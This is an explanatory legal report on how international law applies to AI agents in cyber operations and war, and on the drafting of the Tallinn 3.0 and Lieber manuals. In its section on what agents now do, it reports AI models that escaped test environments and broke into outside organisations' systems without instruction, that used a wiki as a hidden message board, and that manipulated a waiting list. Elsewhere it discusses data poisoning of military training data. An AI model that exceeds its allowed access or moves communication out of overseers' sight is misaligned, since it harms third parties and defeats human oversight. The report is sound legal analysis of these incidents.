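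The definition of a cyber attack has the same difficulty. It covers operations "reasonably expected" to cause injury or damage, which assumes somebody forms an expectation about a specific operation. An officer who gives an agent a general goal can only have expectations about the range of things it might do. Most of the Tallinn experts also thought that a state must intend to coerce another before it can violate the ban on intervention, and it is unclear whose intention would count if an agent chose the coercive step. The rules are still useful, and those that address the state directly, such as the one on sovereignty, are much less affected. But Liivoja notes that AI has already made cyber activities faster and more autonomous, so cases without a human decision about each target are becoming more common.

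### Where Tallinn 3.0 stands

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation for several years. When the Tallinn centre agreed to host it, Schmitt said that states were taking positions on the law through their statements and practice, and that the manual had to change to stay accurate, the University of Reading reported. Schmitt is directing the project again, and Marko Milanovic, who co-wrote the assessment of the customary law study, is co-general editor.

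In 2021 CCDCOE invited experts anywhere in the world to comment online on how the Tallinn Manual's existing rules and commentary should change in light of state practice. This could bring in evidence that a small group would miss, although the editors still decide what to do with it. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its lawyers had contributed to the manual's work on the peaceful settlement of disputes (*Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025).

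The project had not published a manual by early December 2026, and no firm publication date appears to be public. Just Security's biography of Marko Milanovic, the co-general editor, still described the project as ongoing in August. On its general page about the manual, the centre does not mention a third edition but promises a practical reference book of scenarios for cyber commands. Because of the delay, lawyers are still using a text from 2017. An earlier edition, however, would have missed recent state positions, since at least five more states have published theirs since Thailand did. It is unclear how much the new edition will cover AI agents, as the public invitation was about state practice and did not single out AI.

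### Why some texts survived their critics

Strong criticism alone does not ruin an expert text. The customary law study became a standard reference despite opposition from the world's most powerful military. It succeeded largely because it published its evidence and judges had nothing comparable to use. San Remo and the first Tallinn Manual also filled a gap. An expert group that has competitors from the start, or gains one later, has to persuade readers who can easily use another text.

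Disagreement among the experts did more damage when they had no agreed way to record it. The Tallinn members could have their objections included anonymously in the commentary. Several participants in the ICRC's project on direct participation could find no better way to dissent than to have their names removed, and the experts on military uses of space ended up in two separate projects. A convener can reduce this risk by settling at the start who will approve the final text and whether dissenters may write up their own reasons.

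States with something to lose are harder to persuade. The British navy could adopt most of San Remo because the manual's rules were modern and workable. But the environmental rule and the limit on force against fighters would have required armed forces to give up options they wanted to keep, and the states with the most to give up refused. Quick acceptance may therefore show only that a rule requires very little. The countries with the most capable AI agents will have the strongest reasons to object to strict rules, and they will also have most of the practice that experts would need to study.

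## What existing law already says about AI agents in war and cyberspace

No treaty deals specifically with AI agents, so a manual on them would have to restate general rules that states made with people and ordinary machines in mind. Those rules are fairly clear when an army runs the agent. They are much weaker when a private company does, as in the best-known incidents of 2026.

### What agents now do

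Armed forces use AI to sort surveillance data, suggest targets and draft intelligence assessments. Many of these systems are not agents in the sense used here, because a person approves each result, but people can still act on their mistakes before anyone catches them. Cory Alpert describes one such mistake in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*. In September 2026 US forces were preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because they believed that China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials then checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had invented it.

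In Ukraine, some drones use image recognition to keep following a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. The operator has usually chosen the target, but nobody controls the last part of the strike.

State hackers use AI too. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to research satellite and radar technology and to help with scripts. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a much more automated campaign against about thirty organisations. A group that the company judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out most of the steps, and people stepped in at only a few points.

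In several other cases, nobody ordered the intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and reported a fourth in September. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. Outside the laboratory, an agent moved its own user up a waiting list, according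 to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

The case closest to a dispute between states happened in Australia. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent for figures on Australian spending on medicines. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that on 18 June the agent broke into a government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and became able to write files to its server. OpenAI says it discovered the break-in 54 days later, and it told the government 30 days after that. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human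 instruction.

### When an agent's conduct is the act of a state

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules for holding a state responsible. Like an expert manual, they are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them, and *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* calls them the authoritative codification of the subject. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Autonomy affects these two conditions differently, so they need separate treatment.

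Article 4 attributes to a state everything its organs do in their official capacity. These organs include its army, ministries and police. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority, such as a private company running a prison, but only while they are using that authority. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible for both groups when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

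Article 8 attributes the conduct of private persons to a state only if they in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The United States had financed, organised and equipped the contra rebels and helped them to select targets and plan, but the court held that this did not make the rebels' violations acts of the United States. Article 11 also attributes private conduct to a state that later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when it approved the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and kept the hostages there.

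An AI agent is not a state organ, a person or a legal entity, so lawyers look for the person or body that runs it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* warns that the actions of agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is right for most agents, because private companies and individuals run them, but it would be misleading for an agent run by an army. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility applies to a system fielded by a state organ, whether a person or a machine performed the act.

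### A private laboratory's agent enters a hospital

Suppose a private laboratory in State A gives an agent a research task. With no instruction to do so, the agent enters a hospital's server in State B and changes the recorded medicine doses of several hundred patients. Staff notice before anyone is hurt, but the hospital cancels two days of operations while it restores the records. The two states are at peace.

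State A is almost certainly not responsible for the intrusion itself. The laboratory is not a state organ, and even a government research contract would not give it governmental authority. Even if State A licensed or subsidised the laboratory, nobody in the government directed this operation or knew of it. Article 11 would apply only if State A adopted the intrusion as its own, and expressing regret about a domestic company's mistake does not do that.

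State B can argue instead that State A failed in its own duty of due diligence. The classic authority is the *Corfu Channel* case, which defenders of sovereignty in cyberspace also cite. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

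*Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state, and cancelled surgery would probably qualify. Governments disagree on whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands and Japan treat it as law, but Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific rule. In 2015 a UN group of experts had included a similar commitment among its voluntary norms, which sceptics took as a sign that it was not already compulsory.

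Where the duty applies, whether State A breached it depends largely on what it knew and when. If it learned of the intrusion 84 days afterwards, as Australia did with the one on its server, there would be nothing left to stop. If its cyber agency noticed the agent at work and did nothing, or kept quiet while the hospital was still using the false doses, State B would have a strong claim.

The law is less clear on whether State A should have regulated the laboratory beforehand. Just Security says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, and that this duty covers harm from malfunctions as well as misuse. But most of the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent cyber operations that have not yet begun. In their view, a state with no rules on testing agents has not broken the law merely because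 an agent later escapes.

The 2026 disclosures make that position harder to defend. In early 2026, State A could have said that nobody expected a research agent to enter a hospital's network. If a government now hears from its own laboratory about repeated escapes and lets it carry on as before, that government knows about a specific danger. This would not prove that it knew the hospital was at risk, and lawyers would disagree about how specific the knowledge has to be.

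### What State B may do

State B can respond in several ways without proving anything against State A. It can ask for the laboratory's logs, block the laboratory's traffic at its own border, and investigate under its own criminal law. It can also take unfriendly but lawful measures, such as excluding the laboratory from government contracts.

Australia turned to domestic law in November 2026, when its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and another concerns options for an offence of failing to prevent them. Such an offence would help in cases like the hospital's, since ordinary hacking laws usually require a person who meant to break in. The European Union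 could also open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). An expert manual on international law would leave out most of these measures, although they may well do more than international law to change how laboratories behave.

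State B would need a stronger legal basis to break into the laboratory's computers and shut the agent down, because doing so would ordinarily violate State A's sovereignty, at least for those who accept sovereignty as a binding rule. Article 22 excuses countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. But a state may take them only against a state that has broken the law, so State B could not use them if State A had exercised due diligence.

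Article 25 offers a narrower excuse, necessity, which does not require wrongdoing by State A. State B would have to show that the break-in was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of State A. If the agent is still changing doses but the hospital can stop it by disconnecting its server, the plea fails. The plea becomes plausible if disconnection would itself endanger patients and nobody in State A is responding.

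The legal case for using force is even weaker. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, examines the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against private attackers abroad if the country they operate from will not or cannot stop them. The doctrine is controversial, and it requires an armed attack, which two days of cancelled operations would not be. If many patients had died, governments would disagree about both the doctrine and whether an accident can be an armed attack.

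### A military unit runs the same agent

In a variant of this case, a cyber unit in State A's army runs the agent to protect its own network, and the agent changes the hospital's records in the same way. Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses a similar situation in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), asking what happens if a state's defensive system carries out an operation abroad without the knowledge of the people who deployed it.

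The intrusion is now easy to attribute to State A, even if State A never ordered it, because the unit is a state organ under Article 4. Under Article 7, State A would be responsible if a lieutenant had changed the records against orders, and it would be strange to hold it less responsible for what a machine did after the unit chose to switch it on.

State B must still identify an obligation that State A broke. It will probably rely on Rule 4 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which covers sovereignty. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether altering data is enough to violate sovereignty when the equipment keeps working, so State B would do better to argue that the agent interfered with a governmental function. Just Security lists healthcare among the governmental functions that the law protects, but the argument works best if the hospital is part of a public health service and would be much weaker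 for a private cosmetic clinic.

State A may be responsible even if it never intended to interfere with anyone. According to the Commission's commentary, intent matters only where the particular obligation requires it, and nothing in Rule 4 clearly does. States also seem to object to accidental intrusions. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, India expressed regret over a technical malfunction, but Pakistan still protested that the missile had violated its airspace. One protest is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a state can infringe sovereignty without meaning to.

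Without Rule 4, the intrusion could be State A's own act and still not breach any rule, even though it stopped surgery in another country for two days. A government that takes the British view would ask whether State A had intervened coercively. Most of the Tallinn experts required an intention to coerce, which an accident can hardly show. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sees a trade-off behind the dispute, since treating sovereignty as a rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but limits its own operations abroad. Autonomous agents may make the rule less attractive to the states that use them most, because accepting it would make those states answerable for their agents' accidents as well as their planned operations.

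State A might also plead *force majeure* under Article 23, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. This is unlikely to work, because the plea is not available to a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a state that deploys a military agent whose behaviour it can't fully predict has probably done both.

If State B proves a breach, State A must stop the conduct and make reparation, for example by helping to restore the records and paying the hospital's costs. If State A refuses, State B may take countermeasures, such as suspending a data-sharing agreement. These must be proportionate and must not involve force, and State B would normally have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. State B could take the case to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the court's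 jurisdiction.

### Attacks, precautions and weapons reviews

If the two states are at war, international humanitarian law applies to the military unit as well. An officer who sends an agent to disable a hospital violates the ban on attacking civilians, just as one who orders an air strike on it would. Hospitals also have special protection, which *Tallinn Manual 2.0* extends to data integral to running a medical unit. The disagreement over whether data is an "object" therefore matters less for a hospital's records than for a town's tax files.

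The accidental case is more difficult because nobody aimed the agent at the hospital. The main rules here concern precautions. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, even those that fall short of an attack. An officer who cannot supervise each step has to take much of this care before launch, by restricting the networks the agent may enter and making sure someone can stop it. The Protocol also forbids attacks by methods that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective. Using an agent to disrupt enemy logistics could therefore be unlawful if it cannot distinguish an ammunition depot's server from a clinic's.

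These limits make testing important. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A cyber agent built to disable enemy systems fits that description reasonably well, but a program that only summarises intelligence probably does not. A private laboratory has no duty to conduct a review, but a state bound by the Protocol must do so if its army buys the laboratory's agent for use in attacks.

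The law is less clear on when an army has to review the agent again. A missile's design may stay the same for years, but a developer can give an agent a new model or new tools in an afternoon, which may change its behaviour considerably. States have not agreed on how large a change makes the agent a new weapon, or on how reliable it must be. Practice offers little guidance because, as Nayak and colleagues note, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

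They propose a numerical test that gives a system separate marks between 0 and 1 for how well the state understands it and can predict, override and audit it, and for how much time the state has to intervene. The ability to override counts for 30 per cent, understanding and prediction for 25 per cent each, and auditing and time to intervene for 10 per cent each. The pass mark rises with the probability that a target is civilian, reaching 0.98 when that is certain. Their hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, and all eleven real operations they examined score lower. They acknowledge that the weights are illustrative, and that the pass mark depends on a ratio of military advantage to civilian harm that no court has adopted. A manual that claims to restate the law therefore could not include the test as a rule.

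### Why individuals are harder to hold responsible

Nayak and colleagues argue that autonomy barely affects state responsibility but does affect individual responsibility. The hospital case largely supports them on attribution. A war crime requires a person with a guilty mind, but state responsibility does not.

Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a defendant must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. This covers an officer who tells an agent to destroy a hospital's records, but not one who tells it to stop an intrusion and does not expect it to affect a hospital. Prosecutors might instead try command responsibility, which applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But an agent cannot commit a crime, so command responsibility arguably applies only if a person committed one.

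The legal requirement that a commander knew of offences is a further obstacle to holding commanders responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) considers whether it is enough that a commander knew what a system was capable of. It cites the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for crimes in Bosnia. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and required information that had put the commander on notice of offences. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low," was not enough. The Rome Statute is broader because it covers military commanders who "should have known", but an agent may finish its work before it produces any warning.

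The argument about states is less complete than the one about individuals, because state responsibility requires a breach of an obligation as well as attribution. Many obligations, such as due diligence and precautions in attack, require reasonable care, so a state can meet them and still cause harm. Proportionality depends on the harm that an attacker expects. Just Security similarly notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while the actions of agents may be unpredictable. If an army tested an agent thoroughly and the agent still did something that no competent tester would have anticipated, the army may not have broken any of these rules.

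This seems to reward states for not looking too closely at their agents. The usual answer is that the standard is objective: a reasonable armed force would find out how a system behaves before releasing it onto foreign networks, so ignorance may itself prove a lack of care. That answer doesn't help much against an armed force that tested its system in good faith and was still surprised by what it did. Some scholars would therefore make states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons regardless of how much care they took, but states have not adopted that idea.

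Rules that require intent, such as the ban on intervention, raise a similar problem. The International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law was already moving from intentions towards effects in judging uses of force, and that AI strengthens this trend because opaque systems make mental states difficult or impossible to establish. This is a sensible prediction, but it goes too far as a restatement of rules that still require intent, because only states can remove that requirement.

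New law could weaken the existing rules on state responsibility. Nayak and colleagues draft a treaty clause that makes states responsible for what their autonomous cyber systems do, but exempts a state if its system passed their test and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Article 7 gives states no such exemption when their soldiers exceed their orders. In the hospital case, the clause might excuse an army that is responsible under the existing rules.

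### Civilians who launch agents

Large numbers of civilians took part in cyber operations before AI agents were widely available. In February 2022 a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", whose Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Saito and colleagues ask how the law applies when such a volunteer launches an agent. The enemy may lawfully attack the volunteer while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

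Part of the ICRC's test requires the civilian's act to cause the harm directly. Under the guidance, the act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to write an attack script, edits it and runs it against a military network clearly meets this requirement. So does a volunteer who runs an agent but approves every step.

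The third volunteer tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military supplier, launches it and takes no further part. Over the following days, the agents choose the computers, the methods and the timing. Saito and colleagues think the test no longer works here. The harm is many steps from the volunteer's act, and there is no coordinated operation by other people that the volunteer could have joined. The guidance would therefore put the volunteer in the same category as a weapons scientist, who contributes to the war only indirectly and keeps civilian protection.

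Saito and colleagues distinguish launching the agents from laying a mine, which counts as direct participation even if the mine explodes months later. They argue that the mine-layer makes the decisive choices when laying the mine, whereas the agents make theirs after launch. They propose a five-level scale for how much a person fixes at launch, from a complete attack plan at level 1 to only an objective at level 5. They think existing law can handle the first four levels but breaks down at level 5.

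Their distinction is useful, but the example may be easier than they suggest. The volunteer chose one enemy organisation and wanted to damage its network, which looks more like level 4, where a person sets the scope and the system picks targets within it. Launching the agents also resembles laying a mine more than designing one. The timing is a more serious problem. If the agents keep working for three weeks, the volunteer might be a lawful target for all three weeks, even while asleep or at an ordinary job, or only for the few minutes it took to launch them. The first interpretation exposes many civilians to attack, and the second leaves the enemy almost no time to respond.

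Even as a civilian, the volunteer must obey humanitarian law and could be prosecuted for hacking or war crimes. In 2023 ICRC lawyers published eight rules for civilian hackers, one of which is not to use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately. The volunteer's government may also be responsible. If officials named the target and told volunteers to attack it, Article 8 could make the operation an act of the state, but a general appeal for help would probably not be enough.

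### How much law there is to restate

The table sorts the main points by how much of each a manual could state as existing law. Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty could change some entries.

| Point | Status | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| A military unit's agent acts outside its instructions | Settled | The conduct is attributable to the state |
| A private laboratory's agent acts on its own | Settled | The conduct is not attributable unless the state empowered, instructed or controlled the laboratory, or adopted the act |
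| Using an agent to attack civilians or hospitals | Settled | Unlawful, as with any other weapon |
| Review of a new weapon that uses AI | Settled for parties to Additional Protocol I | They must review it; the duty of other states is less clear |
| Sovereignty in cyberspace | Disputed | Many states treat it as a rule, Britain does not, and it is unclear whether altering data is enough |
| Due diligence over private agents | Disputed | States disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace, and experts about whether it requires prevention |
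| Accidental interference by a state's agent | Disputed | Probably enough to violate sovereignty, but not the ban on intervention |
| Force against a private agent's operator abroad | Disputed | Requires at least an armed attack, and many reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine |
| A commander who had no warning of what an agent would do | Disputed | Criminal responsibility is doubtful |
| A civilian who gives an agent only a goal | Disputed | May or may not be direct participation, for an uncertain length of time |
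| How reliable an agent must be to pass a weapons review | No specific rule | States have agreed no figure |
| When an updated agent needs a new review | No specific rule | States have agreed no threshold |
| How soon a state must be told that a foreign company's agent entered its systems | No specific rule | International law sets no deadline for the company |

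## The manual now being written on AI in warfare

A team led from West Point is already trying to set out this unsettled law in a manual. Its directors are Michael Schmitt, who directed both Tallinn Manuals, and Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point and co-director of its Lieber Institute. Klaudia Klonowska is the managing director. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, when the directors first met the drafters. The Lieber Institute promises commanders and legal advisers a "reliable practitioners' guide" to the law on developing, fielding and using military AI. No draft rules appear to be public, so outsiders can judge only the people, the method and the arguments at the project's workshops.

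### Partners, names and dates

The institute has named nine partners in its news updates. Five are American: the Naval War College, the Army Cyber Institute, a research group at the Air Force Academy, the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, and the Reiss Center at New York University. The other four are the University of Reading, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the Netherlands Defence Academy, and the National University of Singapore.

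Partners contribute mainly by holding workshops. The Strauss Center organised one with AI companies in May 2025. That autumn, the Naval War College gathered lawyers and technical experts for five days to work on a contribution about maritime law. In October, the Army Cyber Institute and the Dutch academy held a meeting to support the section on cyber operations.

The project has had three names. Its 2025 announcements used the title *Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. By April 2026 the Singapore partner was calling it the West Point Manual, and the Lieber Institute, which is part of the academy at West Point, now calls it the Lieber Manual. The current name is probably only a few months old, because another copy of the institute's project page still has the original title although it lists a journal issue from mid-2026.

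The institute expects the project to run into 2027. Its Singapore partner, the Centre for International Law, gives 2028 as the publication year in *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law*. Both dates could be right, since the team will need time to edit the text after the drafting ends. But Schmitt is also directing Tallinn 3.0, so he has to divide his time between the two manuals.

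### Drafting, review and the "red team"

Watts explained the method at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026. The Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop*, a report on the meeting, describes an "orthodox approach" that relies on the sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. Like the Tallinn experts, the drafters intend to record a range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one. They do not want to create law. Specialists in each subject contribute to the drafts, editors review them, and a "red team" then challenges them. The drafters plan to consult international experts and states later.

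A red team is a group whose job is to find faults in a plan, and armies and security companies have long used them. None of the earlier manuals seems to have had one under that name, although outside reviewers did some of the same work. If the drafters wrote that an officer must give an agent a list of the networks it may enter, a good red team would ask which states do this because they think the law requires it. If nobody could name any, the drafters would have to derive the rule from the general duty to take precautions, or present it as advice. The value of the exercise depends on who is on the team, because lawyers who trained with the drafters may miss the same faults. The project does not appear to have named the members.

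It is also unclear who will approve the rules. Every member of the Tallinn groups had to accept a rule before it went into the manual. Public accounts of the Lieber project mention directors, drafters, reviewers and consultations, but not a fixed group of experts who must agree to each rule. If the directors make the final decision, the manual will be more consistent, but its rules will be weaker evidence of what lawyers from different countries accept.

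The directors also have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. One expert may think an officer must approve each foreign computer before an agent alters it, while another thinks a general instruction is enough. The commentary can easily include both, but it might omit the view of a third expert who believes that no army may lawfully release an agent onto foreign networks. Publishing the comments that the directors rejected, along with the reasons for rejecting them, would let readers judge those decisions.

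### From autonomous weapons to most military AI

The project started with lethal autonomous weapons. Watts told the Singapore meeting that the project had since expanded to a wider range of military systems, including decision-support tools, which analyse information and suggest targets or plans to a person. The Centre for International Law adds AI-enabled cyber operations, and lists human rights law and the law of state responsibility alongside international humanitarian law.

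This expansion makes the manual much more useful. It adds the army's agent that erases a rented server abroad and a program that gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb. The legal problem with the second is whether the officer has time to check the list.

Workshops have extended the subject. Brigham Young University held one on military operations that are not attacks, and the Naval War College held one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The institute's 2025 annual workshop dealt with legal interoperability, the problem of allies with different legal obligations fighting together. A meeting at Reading in March 2025 led to *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of papers from International Law Studies. It covers the decision to go to war as well as conduct during it, with articles on self-defence, naval operations, biometric identification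 and criminal liability.

The drafters are also looking at earlier stages of a system's development. Jonathan Kwik, a drafter from the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, argued in Singapore that legal scrutiny must cover design, training and testing, because these largely determine how a system later behaves. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore gave the example of data poisoning, in which someone secretly alters a military system's training data. A state could do this to a rival in peacetime, and the rival's weapons might misidentify targets in a war years later. White found that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance on the tampering.

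The wider scope means the drafters now need evidence of state practice on many more subjects. They could write fewer rules where the evidence is thin.

### What divided the experts in Singapore

The Singapore workshop shows the range of views the drafters will have to deal with. The Centre for International Law's programme, *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), lists twenty panel speakers, including some from institutions in China, India, South Korea, Bangladesh, Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia and the Philippines. The speakers were giving their own views, not agreeing on a text.

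They disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University, a member of the second Tallinn group, argued that military AI needs a new binding treaty because current law leaves gaps in accountability and provides too little certainty, but he thought divisions among the major military powers made such a treaty politically difficult. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry speaking in a personal capacity, thought that lawyers already know which law applies and that the hard part is interpreting it. Pisal Chanty of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology said that existing humanitarian law is a sufficient basis for regulating decision-support tools. Dear and Pacholska go further in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*. They see no need for new laws or even guiding principles, because existing law is technology-neutral and holds people accountable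 when they delegate force to machines.

In an interview with Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross says that existing humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones. Gisel still wants states to prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict others.

A manual that restates existing law cannot settle whether states should make a treaty, but that dispute will still affect the drafting. Where no specific rule applies, the drafters must either deduce an answer from a general principle or report a gap in the law. Drafters who think existing law is sufficient will tend to deduce an answer, while those who want a treaty have a reason to report the gap. Having lawyers from both sides review each deduced rule would be a sensible precaution.

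States are unlikely to settle the matter before the drafters finish the manual. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported wide support for such an instrument halfway through a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026. But according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

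### Who answers for a decision made in milliseconds

The panel on responsibility reached no agreement. Drexx Laggui, a security consultant, described a fictional autonomous weapon that kills civilians because of an algorithmic error, within milliseconds and too fast for anyone to review the decision. Laggui argued that investigators could still trace responsibility through the people who bought, tested and deployed the weapon, by examining its training data, its logs and the means of overriding it.

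Fan Yang of Xiamen University doubted that the law can keep treating people and machines separately. An autonomous system can produce results that no person specifically intended or authorised, so Yang proposed assessing the human and the machine together as a "hybrid" agent. Mun-eon Park of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses thought that a person who foresees possible unlawful harm and goes ahead anyway may be criminally liable, but that intent becomes much harder to prove when the system influences the decision. Park's remedies included clearer standards for commanders, and insurance and compensation for victims when nobody can be convicted.

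Of these proposals, Laggui's is the easiest to fit into a restatement, at least on state responsibility. If a state's army deployed the weapon, the weapon's conduct is already attributable to the state, and the records would help to show whether the army took proper precautions. But records of decisions do not in themselves prove a crime, because an engineer who chose poor training data may have been careless without the guilty mind that a war crime requires. Yang's model would be harder to present as existing law, because neither a machine nor a human-machine pair can be a defendant. Park's insurance scheme would need legislation or an agreement between states. The drafters could discuss all three, but they should not give them the same legal status.

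The speakers on data reopened the Tallinn dispute over whether data is an "object". Thanapat Chatinakrob of Thammasat University in Thailand proposed that civilian data should have the same protection as physical infrastructure if it serves a comparable function. This would clearly protect a power company's control data from deletion by an enemy. Whether it would protect a town's tax records is less clear, because the answer depends on how one describes what the records do.

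### Buying a system that nobody can inspect

Bagus Jatmiko, a colonel at the Indonesian Naval Command and Staff College, pointed out that many South-East Asian states buy AI systems rather than develop them and cannot fully audit what they buy. A system trained on foreign data might mistake civilian vessels for military ones in crowded waters such as the South China Sea. Chanty raised a similar worry about land borders. In a scenario based on the Cambodian–Thai border conflict, an AI system misreads troop or civilian movements and endangers a fragile ceasefire.

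The duty to review new weapons puts much of the burden on the buyer. A small navy can test an imported system in its own waters but may not be able to examine the training data. Anviksha Pachori of G D Goenka University in India argued in Singapore that one-off reviews are not enough for systems that keep changing after deployment.

A stronger rule could rest on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák, 2026) summarises Marco Roscini's argument that this duty has consequences for designing, testing and acquiring military AI. A drafter might infer that an exporting state should give buyers the information they need for a legal review. This would matter a great deal to Indonesia, but lawyers disagree about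 how much the article requires a state to do about another state's forces, so the manual could probably present such a rule only as one view.

Participants in Singapore wanted the drafters to include South-East Asian state practice. Finding it will take work, because the evidence may not be where American and European lawyers usually look. Arlina Permanasari of Universitas Trisakti reported that Indonesia has no separate AI law and relies on rules scattered across electronic information, data protection and other fields. Erick Nielson Javier of the National Defence College of the Philippines noted that regional defence discussions have concentrated on cyber governance and non-combat uses. A search limited to national positions on autonomous weapons would miss most of this.

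### The Commission's criteria applied to the project

The table applies the International Law Commission's draft criteria to the project as it stood in early December 2026. The first six are the general criteria for any subsidiary means, and the other five are for expert bodies.

| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Doubtful | Workshops have drawn in Asian experts, but five of the nine named partners are American |
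| Quality of reasoning | Not yet knowable | No rules or commentary are public |
| Expertise | Met | The team has experienced manual writers, military lawyers and technical advice |
| Level of agreement | Not yet knowable | Nobody outside can see which views the drafters share |
| Reception by states and others | Not yet knowable | States have no finished text to accept or reject |
| Mandate, where applicable | Doubtful | No group of states is known to have assigned the task |
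| Character and normative value | Not yet knowable | The book is to state existing law and also guide practitioners, and readers will need to tell the two apart |
| Methodology | Doubtful | The outline is public, but the rules for approving the text are not |
| Subsequent developments | Not yet knowable | The technology and states' views may change before publication |
| Competence in international law | Met | International lawyers lead the project and write for it |
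| Process and basis of selection | Doubtful | No selection criteria or full list of drafters appears to be public |

The mark for expertise depends partly on having technical advice from the start. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point and the Army Cyber Institute, is a drafter and the manual's primary technology adviser, according to Lawfare's *Scott Sullivan*. Watts has identified four technical problems for the drafters: how people interact with the systems, how to classify data, how to explain opaque systems, and how others can exploit the systems' weaknesses. The workshops with companies and military technicians are important because a lawyer advising a technical team can't replace engineers.

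The missing mandate need not do much harm, since none of the private groups behind earlier manuals had a mandate from states generally. A related question is whether the drafters serve in a personal capacity, since Watts and Sullivan both work for the US Military Academy. They can still write independently, but readers would more easily accept that they do if the project published its rules on employers, funding and conflicts of interest.

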